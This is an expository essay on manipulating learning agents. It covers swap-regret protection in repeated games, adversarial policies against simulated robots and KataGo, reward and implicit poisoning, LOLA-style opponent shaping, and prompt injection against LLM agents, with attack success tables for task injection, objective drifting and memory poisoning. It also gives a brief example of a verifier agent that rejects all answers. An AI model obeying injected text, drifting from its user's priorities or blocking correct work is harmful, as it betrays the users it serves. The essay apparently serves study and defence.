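The optimiser would like to play Bottom while the learner plays Right, which gives him 2, but he can't get this by commitment. If he commits to playing Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best response is Mid, and the optimiser gets −2. If he plays Bottom exactly half the time, Right is as good for the learner as Mid, but the optimiser's average payoff from Right is (2 − 2) / 2 = 0. No other commitment does better, so V is 0.

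Now suppose they play 1,000 rounds, and the learner always plays the action with the highest total so far. The optimiser plays Top for the first 500 rounds, after which Left has +50, Right has 0 and Mid has −500. The optimiser then plays Bottom for the rest of the game. Left loses 1 a round and falls to zero after 50 rounds, leaving Right in the lead. Mid gains 1 a round, but from −500 it only draws level with Right at the end.

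| Rounds | Optimiser | Learner | Optimiser's total | Learner's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 500 | Top | Left | 0 | 50 |
| 501 to 550 | Bottom | Left | 0 | −50 |
| 551 to 1,000 | Bottom | Right | 900 | 0 |

The optimiser averages 0.9 a round instead of 0, and its average is 1 in the limit. Mid is the learner's best response in every round after the switch, but the learner's running totals still include 500 rounds of a strategy the optimiser has abandoned. This is a simple case of opponent shaping. All the learner's data are true, so checking for forgeries wouldn't help.

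The learner has zero regret because it earned 0, the same as it would have earned by always playing Mid or always playing Right, its best single actions. It would also have earned 0 against the committed strategy, so by that comparison it lost nothing when the optimiser earned 900, as in a mild optimisation theft. But it could have earned 450 more by playing Mid in the 450 rounds when it played Right.

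That figure is its swap regret. To calculate it, we take all the rounds in which the learner played a given action, find the single replacement that would have earned the most in those rounds, and add up the gains over all actions. A no-swap-regret algorithm makes average swap regret per round tend to zero. Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour showed how to build one from any no-regret algorithm, roughly by keeping a separate record for each action. The record for Right would contain only rounds in which the learner favoured Right. In this game those are mostly Bottom rounds, so the record would soon show that Mid was better.

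### Why low swap regret protects the learner

Deng and colleagues proved that no optimiser can average more than V against a no-swap-regret learner in the long run, where V is the most the optimiser can earn from a strategy when the learner best-responds to it. The proof groups the rounds by the learner's action. Within each group, the optimiser's moves add up to some average strategy. Since the learner has almost no swap regret, its action in that group was nearly a best response to that average, so the optimiser earns at most about V in every group.

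A learner with only two actions, Left and Right, gets this protection from any no-regret algorithm. Replacing Left with Right in every round where it played Left is the same as playing Right throughout, which ordinary regret already covers. The learner is also safe in constant-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. The example therefore needed three actions and payoffs that weren't strictly opposed.

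Exploiting a learner also takes knowledge that the optimiser may not have. In the example he knows the learner's payoffs, but *Learning Local Stackelberg Equilibria from Repeated Interactions with a Learning Agent* (2025) considers an optimiser who doesn't, facing a learner that best-responds to the average of his past play. In some games, he needs at least e^(C/ε) rounds, where C is a constant, to find a commitment that is even locally within ε of the best. If C were 1, he would need at least 22,000 rounds for ε = 0.1 and 485 million for ε = 0.05.

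Protecting a learner against manipulation can make its payoffs easier to discover. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) gives a game in which an optimiser needs exponentially many rounds to find its Stackelberg strategy against mean-based learners, but only polynomially many against any no-swap-regret learner. The no-swap-regret learner, which is the protected one, responds more reliably to the optimiser's current actions, so the optimiser discovers the learner's payoffs sooner.

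### Protection in richer games

*Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2024) examines the question from the learner's side. An algorithm is Pareto-optimal if no other does at least as well for the learner against every kind of optimiser and better against some. No-swap-regret algorithms are Pareto-optimal, but algorithms that guarantee only no regret often are not. Infinitely many other algorithms are also Pareto-optimal, so the result doesn't identify one that every learner should use.

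Low swap regret isn't enough to protect a learner with private information from manipulation. The purchasing program had almost no swap regret at each valuation separately, and the seller still nearly doubled his income. *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2025) introduced a stronger measure, profile swap regret, for "polytope games", a broad class that includes games with private information. It applies to the learner's whole plan, such as what to do at each of the three valuations. An algorithm resists manipulation exactly when its profile swap regret per round tends to zero, and efficient algorithms can achieve this. A learner whose algorithm doesn't meet this condition would do strictly better against at least one optimiser by using an algorithm that does.

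A learner with a limited budget can't avoid regret in every case. Suppose a program can afford to buy kettles in only half of the rounds, and decent ones are on sale in the first half of the game. If it buys them, it will have no money for excellent ones that may appear later, but if it waits, there may be nothing worth buying. *Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games* (2026) therefore uses a weaker standard, which is low regret over any stretch in which the opponent's behaviour is stable. It also changes the benchmark for manipulation, because an optimiser facing a budgeted learner may do best by committing to a plan with two phases instead of a single strategy. The paper reports an algorithm that meets the weaker regret standard and prevents the optimiser from beating the two-phase benchmark.

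Collina, Fullerton and colleagues (2026), in *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games*, call learners non-manipulable if an optimiser can do no better by changing its strategy over time than by playing one fixed, possibly random, strategy. For a single no-regret learner, this is equivalent to having no swap regret. But two learners can be manipulable together even if each has no swap regret.

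In their example, the optimiser plays 0 or 1, and each of two learners tries to match him. He wants them to disagree with each other. Both use the same algorithm, so both play 1 with the same probability p, but they randomise separately and disagree with probability

2p(1 − p)

The two learners disagree most often, half the time, when p is one half. If the optimiser tosses a fair coin each round, chance runs of 0s or 1s pull both learners away from one half, and they disagree a little less often. If he alternates 0, 1, 0, 1, he keeps them almost exactly at one half. The proof shows only that he gains at least about 0.00001 extra per round by doing this, though he may gain more in practice. The learners match him about half the time either way, so an optimiser can manipulate learners without harming them.

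Collina and colleagues also found a joint remedy, in which the learners steer their average play towards outcomes where each responds well to the others and to a fixed strategy of the optimiser. After T rounds, their average play is at most √(2/T) away from such outcomes, a bound of 0.1 after 200 rounds and 0.01 after 20,000. The learners don't need to know what the optimiser wants, but they have to know one another's payoffs and all follow the procedure. If one deviates, the others can detect it when it matters and switch to protecting themselves individually.

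The procedure computes a Nash equilibrium in every round, which can be impractically slow in large games. The paper proves that no efficient method can replace it for games in general, unless finding Nash equilibria is much easier than computer scientists believe.

An optimiser can also do worse against several learners than against one. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) describes a game with two no-regret learners in which the optimiser can't even get its Stackelberg value, which it can always get against a single no-regret learner.

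### Is exploitation unavoidable?

Manheim's 2019 paper describes multi-agent failures as "fundamental to interaction between complex agents", largely because every agent has only an approximate model of its opponents. A no-swap-regret learner has no model of its opponent and tracks only its own payoffs, yet even an optimiser who understands it perfectly can't profit in the long run by manipulating how it learns. This kind of exploitation is therefore avoidable in repeated games with one learner and a fixed list of actions. A reader who asked in 2018 what Manheim's list added to game theory could already have cited Braverman and colleagues' example of a buyer protected from such exploitation.

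The guarantee becomes useful only after many rounds. In Collina and colleagues' example, each learner's expected swap regret is at most 4√T, or 4/√T per round. This per-round bound falls to a tenth of the payoff for a correct match after 1,600 rounds. Someone who buys a kettle every five years would need 8,000 years to play that many rounds, while a trading program can play them in a morning.

The Stackelberg value can also be bad for the learner. Suppose a kettle is always worth 4 to a buyer and the seller commits to a price of 3.99. Buying is the best response, so a no-swap-regret buyer will learn to pay 3.99 every time. The seller isn't manipulating the buyer in the technical sense, but he gets almost all the value. A buyer who could commit first to paying no more than 2 could do much better.

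Most importantly for the toy models, a learner measures regret in its own payoffs, which are its metric M. If a shopping program's payoff comes from star ratings, low swap regret means it couldn't have earned many more stars by swapping one choice for another. A seller doesn't have to manipulate the program's learning if the seller can design kettles that please reviewers for a month and burn out in the third year. The program can have no swap regret and still keep buying kettles that don't last.

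## 2017-2025: experiments with trained game-playing and reinforcement-learning agents

Low swap regret protects a learner that chooses from a short list of actions over thousands of rounds, but robots and game-playing programs face far more situations than such a learner does. Most of them use reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards (its metric) and adjusts its policy, the rule it uses to choose actions, to earn more. Researchers have attacked such agents after training, during training, and while both sides keep learning. Most of the experiments date from before 2025, so their win rates are for older systems, but later work has applied some of the methods to language models.

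### Falling over on purpose

Developers often train and test an agent, then freeze it so that it stops learning. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) tested whether an opponent could beat a frozen agent through the opponent's movements alone. The victims were simulated robots that other researchers had trained by self-play, meaning against old versions of their opponents, for at least 680 million time steps. The attacker could observe a victim's actions but had no access to its internal workings.

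Because the victim's policy is fixed, the attacker can treat the victim as part of the environment and learn to beat it with ordinary reinforcement learning. Training the attacker took 20 million time steps, less than 3% of the number used to train the victim.

In one game, a humanoid runner has to get past a humanoid blocker. A normally trained blocker won 47% of the time, while the adversarial blocker won 86% of the time without ever standing up. It dropped to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched.

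Gleave and colleagues then replaced the runner's information about the blocker's position with a fixed, typical value. This blinded runner beat the adversary in 99% of games, although it lost to the normal blocker 78% of the time instead of 47%. Seeing the opponent therefore helped the runner against normal play, but it did much worse against the adversary when it could see. Blockers that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of games, so the strangeness of the adversary's behavior doesn't by itself explain the result.

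The attack had limits. In a sumo game, a player who falls loses at once, so the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. Against two other victims, the adversary won only 62% and 45% of games, less often than normal opponents did. It did much worse when both players were four-legged robots. Gleave and colleagues suggest that a victim is more vulnerable when the adversary controls more of what the victim observes, and a four-legged opponent has fewer joints to observe. Four-legged robots are also harder to topple, which could explain part of the difference.

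Training the runner further against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate from 87% to about 10%. A runner trained only against the adversary lost its ability to play against the normal blocker. A runner trained against both did better but still lost to the normal blocker 57% of the time, up from 48%. Gleave and colleagues then repeated the attack on the retrained runners, and the new adversaries won at least as often as the first had. The new adversaries physically blocked the runner by lying on the ground and tripping it.

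### A Go program that was sure it was winning

Those robots played worse than humans would, and more skilled agents might not have had the same weakness. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tried the same approach on KataGo, a program that plays Go far better than any human. The two players in Go take turns placing stones on a board and capture each other's stones by surrounding them. KataGo uses a neural network to suggest moves and estimate the chance of winning, then searches ahead. The number of "visits" measures how much it searches before each move.

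The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't read its weights. It trained by playing KataGo and used KataGo's network to predict its replies when searching ahead. The first adversary tricked KataGo, when it played without search, into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules KataGo used. The adversary won 99.9% of games after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing when passing could still change the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against it.

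The researchers repeated the attack on the patched version of KataGo, this time using about 14% of KataGo's training compute, and produced an adversary with a different strategy. It builds a small group of stones for KataGo to surround, then surrounds KataGo's ring from the outside and captures it. This "cyclic" adversary loses to human amateurs, but it won 97.3% of games against the original KataGo at 4,096 visits, a level at which KataGo is much stronger than the best humans.

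In games that KataGo lost to the adversary, its estimated chance of winning was typically above 99% for most of the game and often collapsed just one move before the capture. According to the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the estimate could stay high many moves after the position was beyond saving. The adversary's estimate of its own chances was less extreme and changed much more slowly.

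This attack is close to goal poisoning. KataGo's goal is to win, its metric is its estimated chance of winning, and the adversary steers the game towards positions where that estimate is badly wrong. The network repeatedly misjudges one kind of position, so the error isn't random noise. More search helped, but raising the visits from 4,096 to 10 million, about 2,400 times as many, only reduced the adversary's win rate to 72% (over 50 games), and each move could then take more than an hour.

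A Go expert on the team learned the trick from the adversary's games and used it to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time on a public server. He won even after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo 2-1 in July 2026 with a two-stone head start. Shin won the deciding game by building territory, so his match shows KataGo's ordinary strength and doesn't test this weakness.

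Go is a two-player zero-sum game, so an unexploitable strategy exists, and an idealised form of self-play converges to one. In practice, self-play stops far short of such a strategy. KataGo had learned by playing against itself, and it never tried this trick in those games.

### Attempts to train the weakness away

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its training games from cyclic positions. By May 2023, the original adversary almost never beat the new networks. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against those networks, and its win rate recovered.

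Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was KataGo's own, with more than a year of such training. The second was nine rounds of training in which a victim learned to beat the latest adversary and the adversary then looked for a new way to win. The third was a Go program built around a vision transformer, which processes the board differently from KataGo's convolutional network. They chose it because KataGo's developer had suggested that the convolutional network judges whether stones are safe by a local method that fails for large groups.

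New adversaries beat all of them. The victim's visits matter a great deal to the win rates:

| Defended victim | Adversary | Victim's visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 27% |
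| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic, with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Victim after nine rounds | Final adversary of the arms race | 65,536 | 42% |
| Victim after nine rounds | Separately trained cyclic | 512 | 81% |
| Victim after nine rounds | Separately trained cyclic | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, an article by FAR.AI, the nonprofit where several of the researchers worked. In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and the rules against repeating a position then forbid the recapture it needs.

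The defences helped somewhat. The separately trained adversary almost never won once the nine-round victim searched more, and attacks on defended networks generally needed more work for each win. The final victim of the arms race also beat every earlier adversary it had met. But it had learned to handle only particular versions of the trick, and a small change in the shape of the inner group fooled it again. To a human, the versions differ only slightly and are all easy to answer.

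Finding a new attack takes much more computing power than defending against a known one. In the arms race, the search for attacks used 18 times as much computing power as the training against them. Tseng and colleagues therefore suggest faster ways of finding attacks, training methods that keep a varied population of opponents, and victims that keep updating while under attack. These results are about networks from 2022 to 2024, so they don't show how well the latest KataGo would resist a new adversary.

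### Changing the rewards during training

An attacker who reaches the victim before its training ends can choose what it learns to do. In reward poisoning, the attacker alters the rewards so that a policy of his choice, the target policy, becomes the best one. He wants to change the rewards as little as possible, since large changes are easier to notice.

Suppose a purchasing program is learning which of two suppliers to use. An order from supplier A earns it 1 on average, and an order from supplier B earns 0.6. B's owner can edit the rewards and wants his firm to come out ahead by at least 0.1, so that the program reliably learns to prefer it. If d_A and d_B are his changes to the two rewards, his problem is

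minimise |d_A| + |d_B|

subject to 0.6 + d_B ≥ 1 + d_A + 0.1

He has to shift the difference by 0.5. He can add 0.5 to B's reward, take 0.5 from A's, or do some of each, and the total change is the same. If large edits are disproportionately risky and he minimises the sum of squares instead, he should add 0.25 to B's reward and take 0.25 from A's.

If the program rarely orders from A, he needs far fewer edits to lower the rewards from A than to raise the rewards from B. Suppose the program places 1,000 orders during training and only 50 of them go to A. Adding 0.5 to every reward from B takes 950 edits totaling 475, while subtracting 0.5 from every reward from A takes 50 edits totaling 25. If he edits only the rewards from A, someone who audits the program's dealings with B would find every reward correct.

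In *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Mohammadi, Nöther and colleagues (2023) note that, in general, an attacker with no limits on his edits can force any target policy without changing the rewards that the policy itself earns. Limits can stop him, however. For example, if B's owner can change each reward by at most 0.2, he can shift the difference in reward by only 0.4, and the program still won't prefer B by the required margin.

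Longer tasks have more constraints, because the target policy has to beat every other policy. With two possible actions in each of 20 situations, there are over a million policies. The attacker usually needs to check only the 20 policies that differ from the target in a single situation, if the agent will keep visiting every situation whatever it does.

### Poisoning data that several agents share

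When several agents learn from the same records, what one of them should do depends on what the others learn. The prisoner's dilemma gives a simple example. *LOQA* (2024), which is about learning in such games, uses these payoffs, with the row player's first:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| Defect | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

Defecting is better by 1 whatever the other agent does, so both defect and get −2. Someone who can edit the recorded rewards and wants both agents to learn to cooperate could lower the reward for defecting against a cooperator from 0 to −1.1. Neither agent could then gain by defecting alone. This changes each agent's rewards by only 1.1, but mutual defection also remains stable, so the agents may still learn to defect.

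To make sure both agents cooperate, he also has to lower the reward for mutual defection from −2 to −3.1. Cooperating then earns each agent 0.1 more than defecting, whatever the other does, so each learns to cooperate without having to predict the other. This doubles the total change to each agent's rewards, to 2.2. The extra change is needed only because both agents are learning. If an attacker has one victim and the victim's partner is fixed, he needs to change only the rewards the victim gets against what that partner does.

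### Changing only a partner's behaviour

Many attackers can't edit a victim's rewards, because the victim may calculate them internally, for instance from its own sensors. Mohammadi and colleagues studied what they call implicit poisoning, in which the attacker instead controls the victim's peer agent and changes how that peer behaves while the victim is learning.

Their smallest example can be illustrated with two robots in a warehouse with two doors. The victim earns 1 if it goes to the same door as its partner, 0 if it goes to the other, and r if it stays at its base. By default, the partner always goes to the left door, so the victim should learn to go there too. The attacker wants the victim to learn to stay at its base instead.

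If the partner goes left with probability p, the left door is worth p to the victim, the right door 1 − p and the base r. The attacker needs

r ≥ p + ε and r ≥ 1 − p + ε

where ε is the margin by which staying put has to win. The best he can do is to set p at one half, so the attack is possible only if r is at least 0.5 + ε. With r = 0.7 and ε = 0.1, any p between 0.4 and 0.6 works. The smallest departure from the partner's normal behaviour is p = 0.6, so the partner goes to the wrong door 40% of the time. With r = 0.5, no behaviour of the partner will do. A reward poisoner would have no such difficulty, as he could simply raise r to 1.1.

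The victim's experience in this attack is genuine, because its partner really was unreliable and staying at base really was the best response. If the attacker then lets the partner return to normal and someone freezes the victim's policy, the victim will keep earning 0.7 at base when it could earn 1 at the left door. An inspector who compared the recorded rewards with the true ones would find no discrepancy, much as Timber Hill had no false data to find because the Norwegian traders' purchases were real.

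An attacker often can't tell which policies he can force on a victim. Mohammadi and colleagues proved that it is NP-hard even to decide whether any behaviour of the peer would force the victim into a given target policy. The problem is hard because the peer can influence both the situations the victim ends up in and the rewards it earns there. When the peer affects only the rewards, an efficient method exists.

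They also tested search methods in simulations. In one, the victim managed a warehouse's stock, and the attacker controlled demand, which was normally random. The attacker wanted the victim to keep restocking to seven items. In another, two agents moved along a line or around a plane, and the victim's reward depended on its distance from a goal. The attacker wanted the victim to stop at a certain distance from that goal. The attacks found by search generally changed the peer's normal behaviour less than simpler methods did. Forcing a policy became harder when the victim learned less precisely or when the attacker controlled the peer only part of the time. The researchers used small environments adapted to suit the attack, so the experiments show that it can work but give little evidence of how often a real attacker would have enough influence.

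### Shaping an opponent that keeps learning

If the victim never stops learning, the attacker can keep steering it. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017), by Foerster and colleagues, introduced a method for doing this, known as LOLA. An ordinary learner adjusts its own parameters, θ₁, to increase its payoff V₁(θ₁, θ₂), and treats the other agent's parameters θ₂ as fixed. A LOLA agent increases

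V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η × ∂V₂/∂θ₂

Δθ₂ is the step the opponent is about to take to improve its own payoff, and η is the opponent's learning rate. The size and direction of that step depend on θ₁. When the LOLA agent computes its change to θ₁, it differentiates through the opponent's update to include the effect on what the opponent will learn.

A reduced version of the repeated prisoner's dilemma shows the difference this makes. In the payoffs above, cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other player 2. Suppose the opponent cooperates in a share q of rounds, and agent 1 returns a share k of that cooperation and otherwise defects. Then

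V₁ = −2 + 2q − kq

V₂ = −2 + 2kq − q

The opponent gains from cooperating more if k is above one half, and its next step is η × (2k − 1). Let q = 0.5 and η = 0.5, and suppose agent 1 is considering whether to raise k from 0.6 to 0.7:

| | k = 0.6 | k = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| V₁ if the opponent doesn't change | −1.30 | −1.35 |
| q after the opponent's next step | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| V₁ after that step | −1.16 | −1.09 |

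An ordinary learner responds to the values in the first row by lowering k, because returning favours reduces its own payoff. Once k is below one half, the opponent has no reason to cooperate either, and both end up defecting. A LOLA agent uses the last row instead and raises k, but it needs a rough estimate of how fast the opponent learns. With η = 0.1, V₁ after the opponent's step would be −1.27 at k = 0.6 and −1.30 at k = 0.7, so a LOLA agent would also lower k.

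In the full game, two ordinary learners reliably end in mutual defection. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) describes two LOLA agents as learning something close to tit-for-tat, where each cooperates with high probability if the other has just cooperated and defects if the other has just defected. Neither agent's objective includes the other's payoff.

The same calculation can lead to extortion. In the reduced game, an opponent facing k = 1 learns to always cooperate, and both players get −1. But it also learns to always cooperate at k = 0.51, though more slowly. Agent 1 then gets −0.51, while the opponent gets −1.98, barely more than the −2 it would get if both defected. An agent that cares only about its own payoff and can commit to a value of k does best with the lowest value that keeps the opponent cooperating, which is its Stackelberg strategy in this game.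 The opponent can resist only by refusing to learn from its own rewards or by shaping agent 1 in return.

Each LOLA agent treats the other as a simple learner, one it can steer without having to adapt itself. *COLA* (2022) calls this behaviour "arrogant". LOLA also looks only one step ahead, and it needs the opponent's parameters or a good estimate of them. A later method, M-FOS, removed these limitations by treating the opponent's whole course of learning as one long game and finding out by trial and error how to steer the opponent.

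### Paying the other agent

An agent can influence a learner more openly by paying it. Suppose agent 1 in the prisoner's dilemma pays the other agent 1.1 each time it cooperates. The other agent now gets 0.1 more from cooperating than from defecting, whatever agent 1 does. If agent 1 keeps defecting, it gets 0 − 1.1 = −1.1, and the other gets −3 + 1.1 = −1.9. Both do better than the −2 they get when both defect, but agent 1 takes nine-tenths of the gain. If each pays the other on the same terms, both cooperate, the payments cancel out and both get −1.

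An agent can learn how much to pay another agent the way a LOLA agent learns how much to reciprocate, by working out how a slightly larger payment would change the receiver's next learning step. The payment adds a term to the receiver's reward, so, like the bounty in the cobra effect, it may encourage behavior the payer didn't want.

### Language models as shapers and victims

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) reports the first tests of opponent shaping on large language models. LOLA's derivatives are impractical for models of that size, so the researchers adapted the trial-and-error approach. Both players were copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. Each received a written description of the game and answered with a single token, such as C or D.

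The victim saw only the last round's moves and updated its weights after each block of 20 rounds. The shaper also saw a running count of past outcomes, and it updated only after five blocks, to maximise its total payoff over all 100 rounds. It could therefore learn that accepting a lower payoff in an early block could increase its later payoffs through the effect on the victim.

Two ordinary learners again ended up defecting against each other. When one was a shaper, it led the other learner into outcomes that favoured the shaper in the prisoner's dilemma, chicken and matching pennies (where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ). In games where both players could gain by coordinating, shapers trained by the same method steered their partners towards better results for both.

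Matching pennies is a zero-sum game with two actions, so any no-regret algorithm would protect the learner in the long run. The language model still lost, so the usual reinforcement learning method for training language models doesn't provide that protection, at least over games of this length.

The implications for deployed language models are less clear. The victim was tiny by current standards, did no reasoning before it answered, and updated its weights during play, whereas deployed models commonly have fixed weights. A deployed model can still adapt to earlier text in a conversation, but the experiment didn't test whether an opponent can shape that kind of learning, because the victim's prompt held only one round of history.

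### Goal, metric or policy

None of these attacks changes the victim's goal in the sense of what its builder wants it to do. The runner's builder still wants it to get past the blocker, and KataGo's developers still want it to win.

Reward poisoning is goal co-option in Manheim's sense because it changes the metric through direct access. Payments also change the metric, but the victim's owner receives the money, so the new metric may serve the owner's goal as well as the old one did.

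Implicit poisoning and opponent shaping change the policy that the victim learns without changing its reward function. Implicit poisoning is hard to classify in Manheim's scheme. It fits his 2019 definition of co-option because the attacker takes over a partner that the victim relies on, but the attacker alters the victim's rewards, labels, inputs or outputs only by acting in the world.

The adversarial blocker and the Go adversaries exploit existing weaknesses in the victim's policy without changing the victim. Part of KataGo's weakness is that its internal estimate of its chance of winning is wrong for cyclic positions. After reward poisoning, an owner can restore the true rewards and retrain the agent, but KataGo was trained on whether it won, so its developers had no faulty reward to correct. They had to find the positions it misjudged, and adversaries kept finding more.

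## 2023-2026: language-model agents whose objectives arrive as text

KataGo's objective was fixed when its developers trained it, but a language-model agent gets its task in ordinary language each time someone uses it. The developer writes a "system prompt" describing the agent's role, the user adds a request, and the agent reads whatever its tools return, such as web pages, emails and messages from other agents. All of this reaches the model as one stream of text. Developers mark the source of each part, and the model is trained to follow those marks, but nothing guarantees that it will.

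If a review ended with a request for the most expensive kettle, an older shopping program would count the stars and ignore the request, because it treats the whole review as data. A language model processes that sentence in the same way as the user's request and may act on it. Attacking an agent with such text is called prompt injection. In the direct form, the attacker adds an instruction to the user's request. In the indirect form, which Greshake and colleagues described in 2023, the attacker puts the instruction in material that the agent will read later.

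Goal co-option in Manheim's 2019 sense requires control over something the victim runs on or relies on, but a seller who injects an instruction into a product page controls only that page. If the page counted as something the agent relies on, every fake review would be co-option too. It seems more accurate to say that the agent now infers its task from evidence, which an opponent can forge. For example, a product page could use input spoofing to change the agent's objective by falsely claiming that the user now prefers premium brands.

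Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, reviewed 116 papers and traced every surveyed attack on agents' use of tools to one cause, "principal trust inversion". This happens when an agent gives outside text the trust it owes to the person it works for. Chu classified the papers alone, so the finding of a single cause depends partly on one person's judgement.

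### Replacing the task

*AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents 644 attacks on agents in 28 simulated settings, including email, online shopping and office software. The user is the attacker in two of the five types of attack, while in the other three the attacker can only write text that the agent will come across. One language model plans each attack, a second writes the text and revises it when it fails, and a third judges whether the attack worked.

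In an obvious injection, the attacker tells the agent that an important new task takes priority. AgentLAB's "task injection" is more gradual, leading the agent to the attacker's task through steps that each seem to follow from the one before. Suppose a user asks an agent to add an event to her calendar, and the attacker wants it to send an email. The first inserted passage gives the agent a reason to search her inbox, and a passage there gives it a reason to send the email.

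The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded. The last two columns are for attacks that change the agent's priorities or its memory.

| Model | Single injected message | Task injection | Objective drifting | Memory poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | 81.9 | 93.1 | 92.2 | 48.0 |
| Llama-3.1 | 50.7 | 86.8 | 67.4 | 34.6 |
| GPT-4o | 62.5 | 79.9 | 79.2 | 63.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.1 | 21.5 | 73.7 | 51.3 |
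| Gemini 3 Flash | 41.0 | 43.1 | 15.8 | 67.3 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.3 | 38.8 |

(The paper puts GPT-5.1's average over all five types of attack at about 70%, but its five rates average 60%.)

GPT-5.1 almost always ignored a single injected message but followed about a fifth of the task injections. Claude resisted both. The attacker in the task injection tests could see every tool the agent used and its intermediate reasoning, which someone writing a web page normally can't. An outsider would therefore probably succeed less often with the same effort. All six models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones.

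### Shifting it gradually

In objective drifting, the agent keeps its task but changes its priorities. Jiang and colleagues told a shopping agent to minimise cost, then added passages favouring quality or particular brands to search results and product descriptions. The agent encountered more of these passages as it browsed.

In one example, the user wanted a quick-drying T-shirt for less than $70. The agent saw prices from $13.71 to $59.99. Without the inserted text it bought a shirt for $13.71, and with it a "Pro" version for $49.99. The paper scores these purchases 1.0 and 0.22 for frugality, which fits a scale running from the dearest price seen to the cheapest:

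(59.99 − 49.99) / (59.99 − 13.71) = 0.22

The second shirt was still the right size and within the user's limit, so someone checking the order against her stated requirements might not notice that the agent had stopped trying to save her money. The agent read the prices correctly and only gave them less weight, so this isn't goal poisoning.

Jiang and colleagues' own tests cast doubt on their claim that the attack is hard to detect because each passage looks harmless by itself. Some passages were presented as the user's new wishes or a company purchasing policy, and others directly contradicted the instruction to save money. A small program trained to recognise malicious instructions cut the success rate from 73.7% to 7.8% for GPT-5.1 and from 92.2% to 25.3% for Qwen-3. It made no difference for Gemini or Claude, which already had low rates. The comparison covers only attacks, so it doesn't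 show how many honest product descriptions the program would block.

Repeating the user's request at every step was less effective, reducing GPT-5.1's rate to 31.0% and GPT-4o's from 79.2% to 51.7%. If the agents had simply forgotten the request during a long session, reminding them should have worked better.

The detector did much worse against memory poisoning, which better fits the description "harmless in isolation". Some agents save facts about their user for later sessions. The attacker hides a short statement, worded like an ordinary preference, in an email or a product page, and the memory system stores it. In a later session, the agent retrieves the false preference and uses it to justify an action it would normally refuse. Each statement was at most 15 words, and the attackers discarded any that another model rated too suspicious. The detector lowered the attack's success rate only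 from 51.3% to 38.5% on GPT-5.1 and from 38.8% to 32.7% on Claude.

### Drift without an attacker

An agent can also lose its objective without outside interference. Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, define goal drift as a temporary subgoal coming to dominate the overall task. In one example, an agent has to identify an actress and then find out something else about her. Its first search, about a film, identifies her, but it runs three more searches on that film instead of moving on to the second step.

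In a team, the subgoal may be one member's whole job. A verifier's job, for example, is to stop wrong answers, and if it is scored only on that, it can get a perfect score by rejecting everything. Suppose the other agents always find the right answer but can submit it only three times, and that the verifier's decisions are independent. If the verifier wrongly rejects 20% of right answers, the team fails 0.2³ = 0.8% of the time. If it rejects 80% of them, the team fails 51% of the time. A detector for malicious text would not catch this, because every agent means what it writes.

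Shen and colleagues address drift with a separate "steering agent" that reads the goal and the work so far, judges whether stepping in would change the outcome, and if so writes a correction. After training by reinforcement learning, the agent raised scores on question-answering tests by 6.66 points on average while intervening less than once per task. Without that training, the same model raised them by 1.84 points. In a team of five roles, the untrained steering agent made results worse, while the trained one improved them by 5.34 points. The scores measure correct answers, so some of the gain may have come from fixing mistakes other than drift.

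### A compromised member of the team

An attacker who gains control of one agent can use its messages to influence the others without needing access to them. The controlled agent's objective is co-opted in Manheim's sense.

*TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) tested teams of four agents working in education, law, finance, healthcare or news against 300 attacks of six types. For three types, the researchers rewrote the system prompts of one or more agents. A "Byzantine" agent produces wrong or nonsensical output, colluding agents work together towards a harmful goal, and contradicting agents have similar jobs but give conflicting information. The other three types were direct injection, indirect injection and impersonation, in which a request is presented as coming from someone in authority.

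The researchers also varied how the agents worked together. In one arrangement, a central agent assigned all the work. In another, the agents took turns in a fixed order, and in a third, each agent chose who went next. These are the average success rates over ten models, in per cent, calculated from the paper's results for each model:

| Attack | Central agent | Fixed turns | Agents hand over |
|---|---|---|---|
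| Direct injection | 82 | 79 | 68 |
| Impersonation | 78 | 80 | 82 |
| Indirect injection | 27 | 56 | 52 |
| Byzantine agent | 44 | 47 | 47 |
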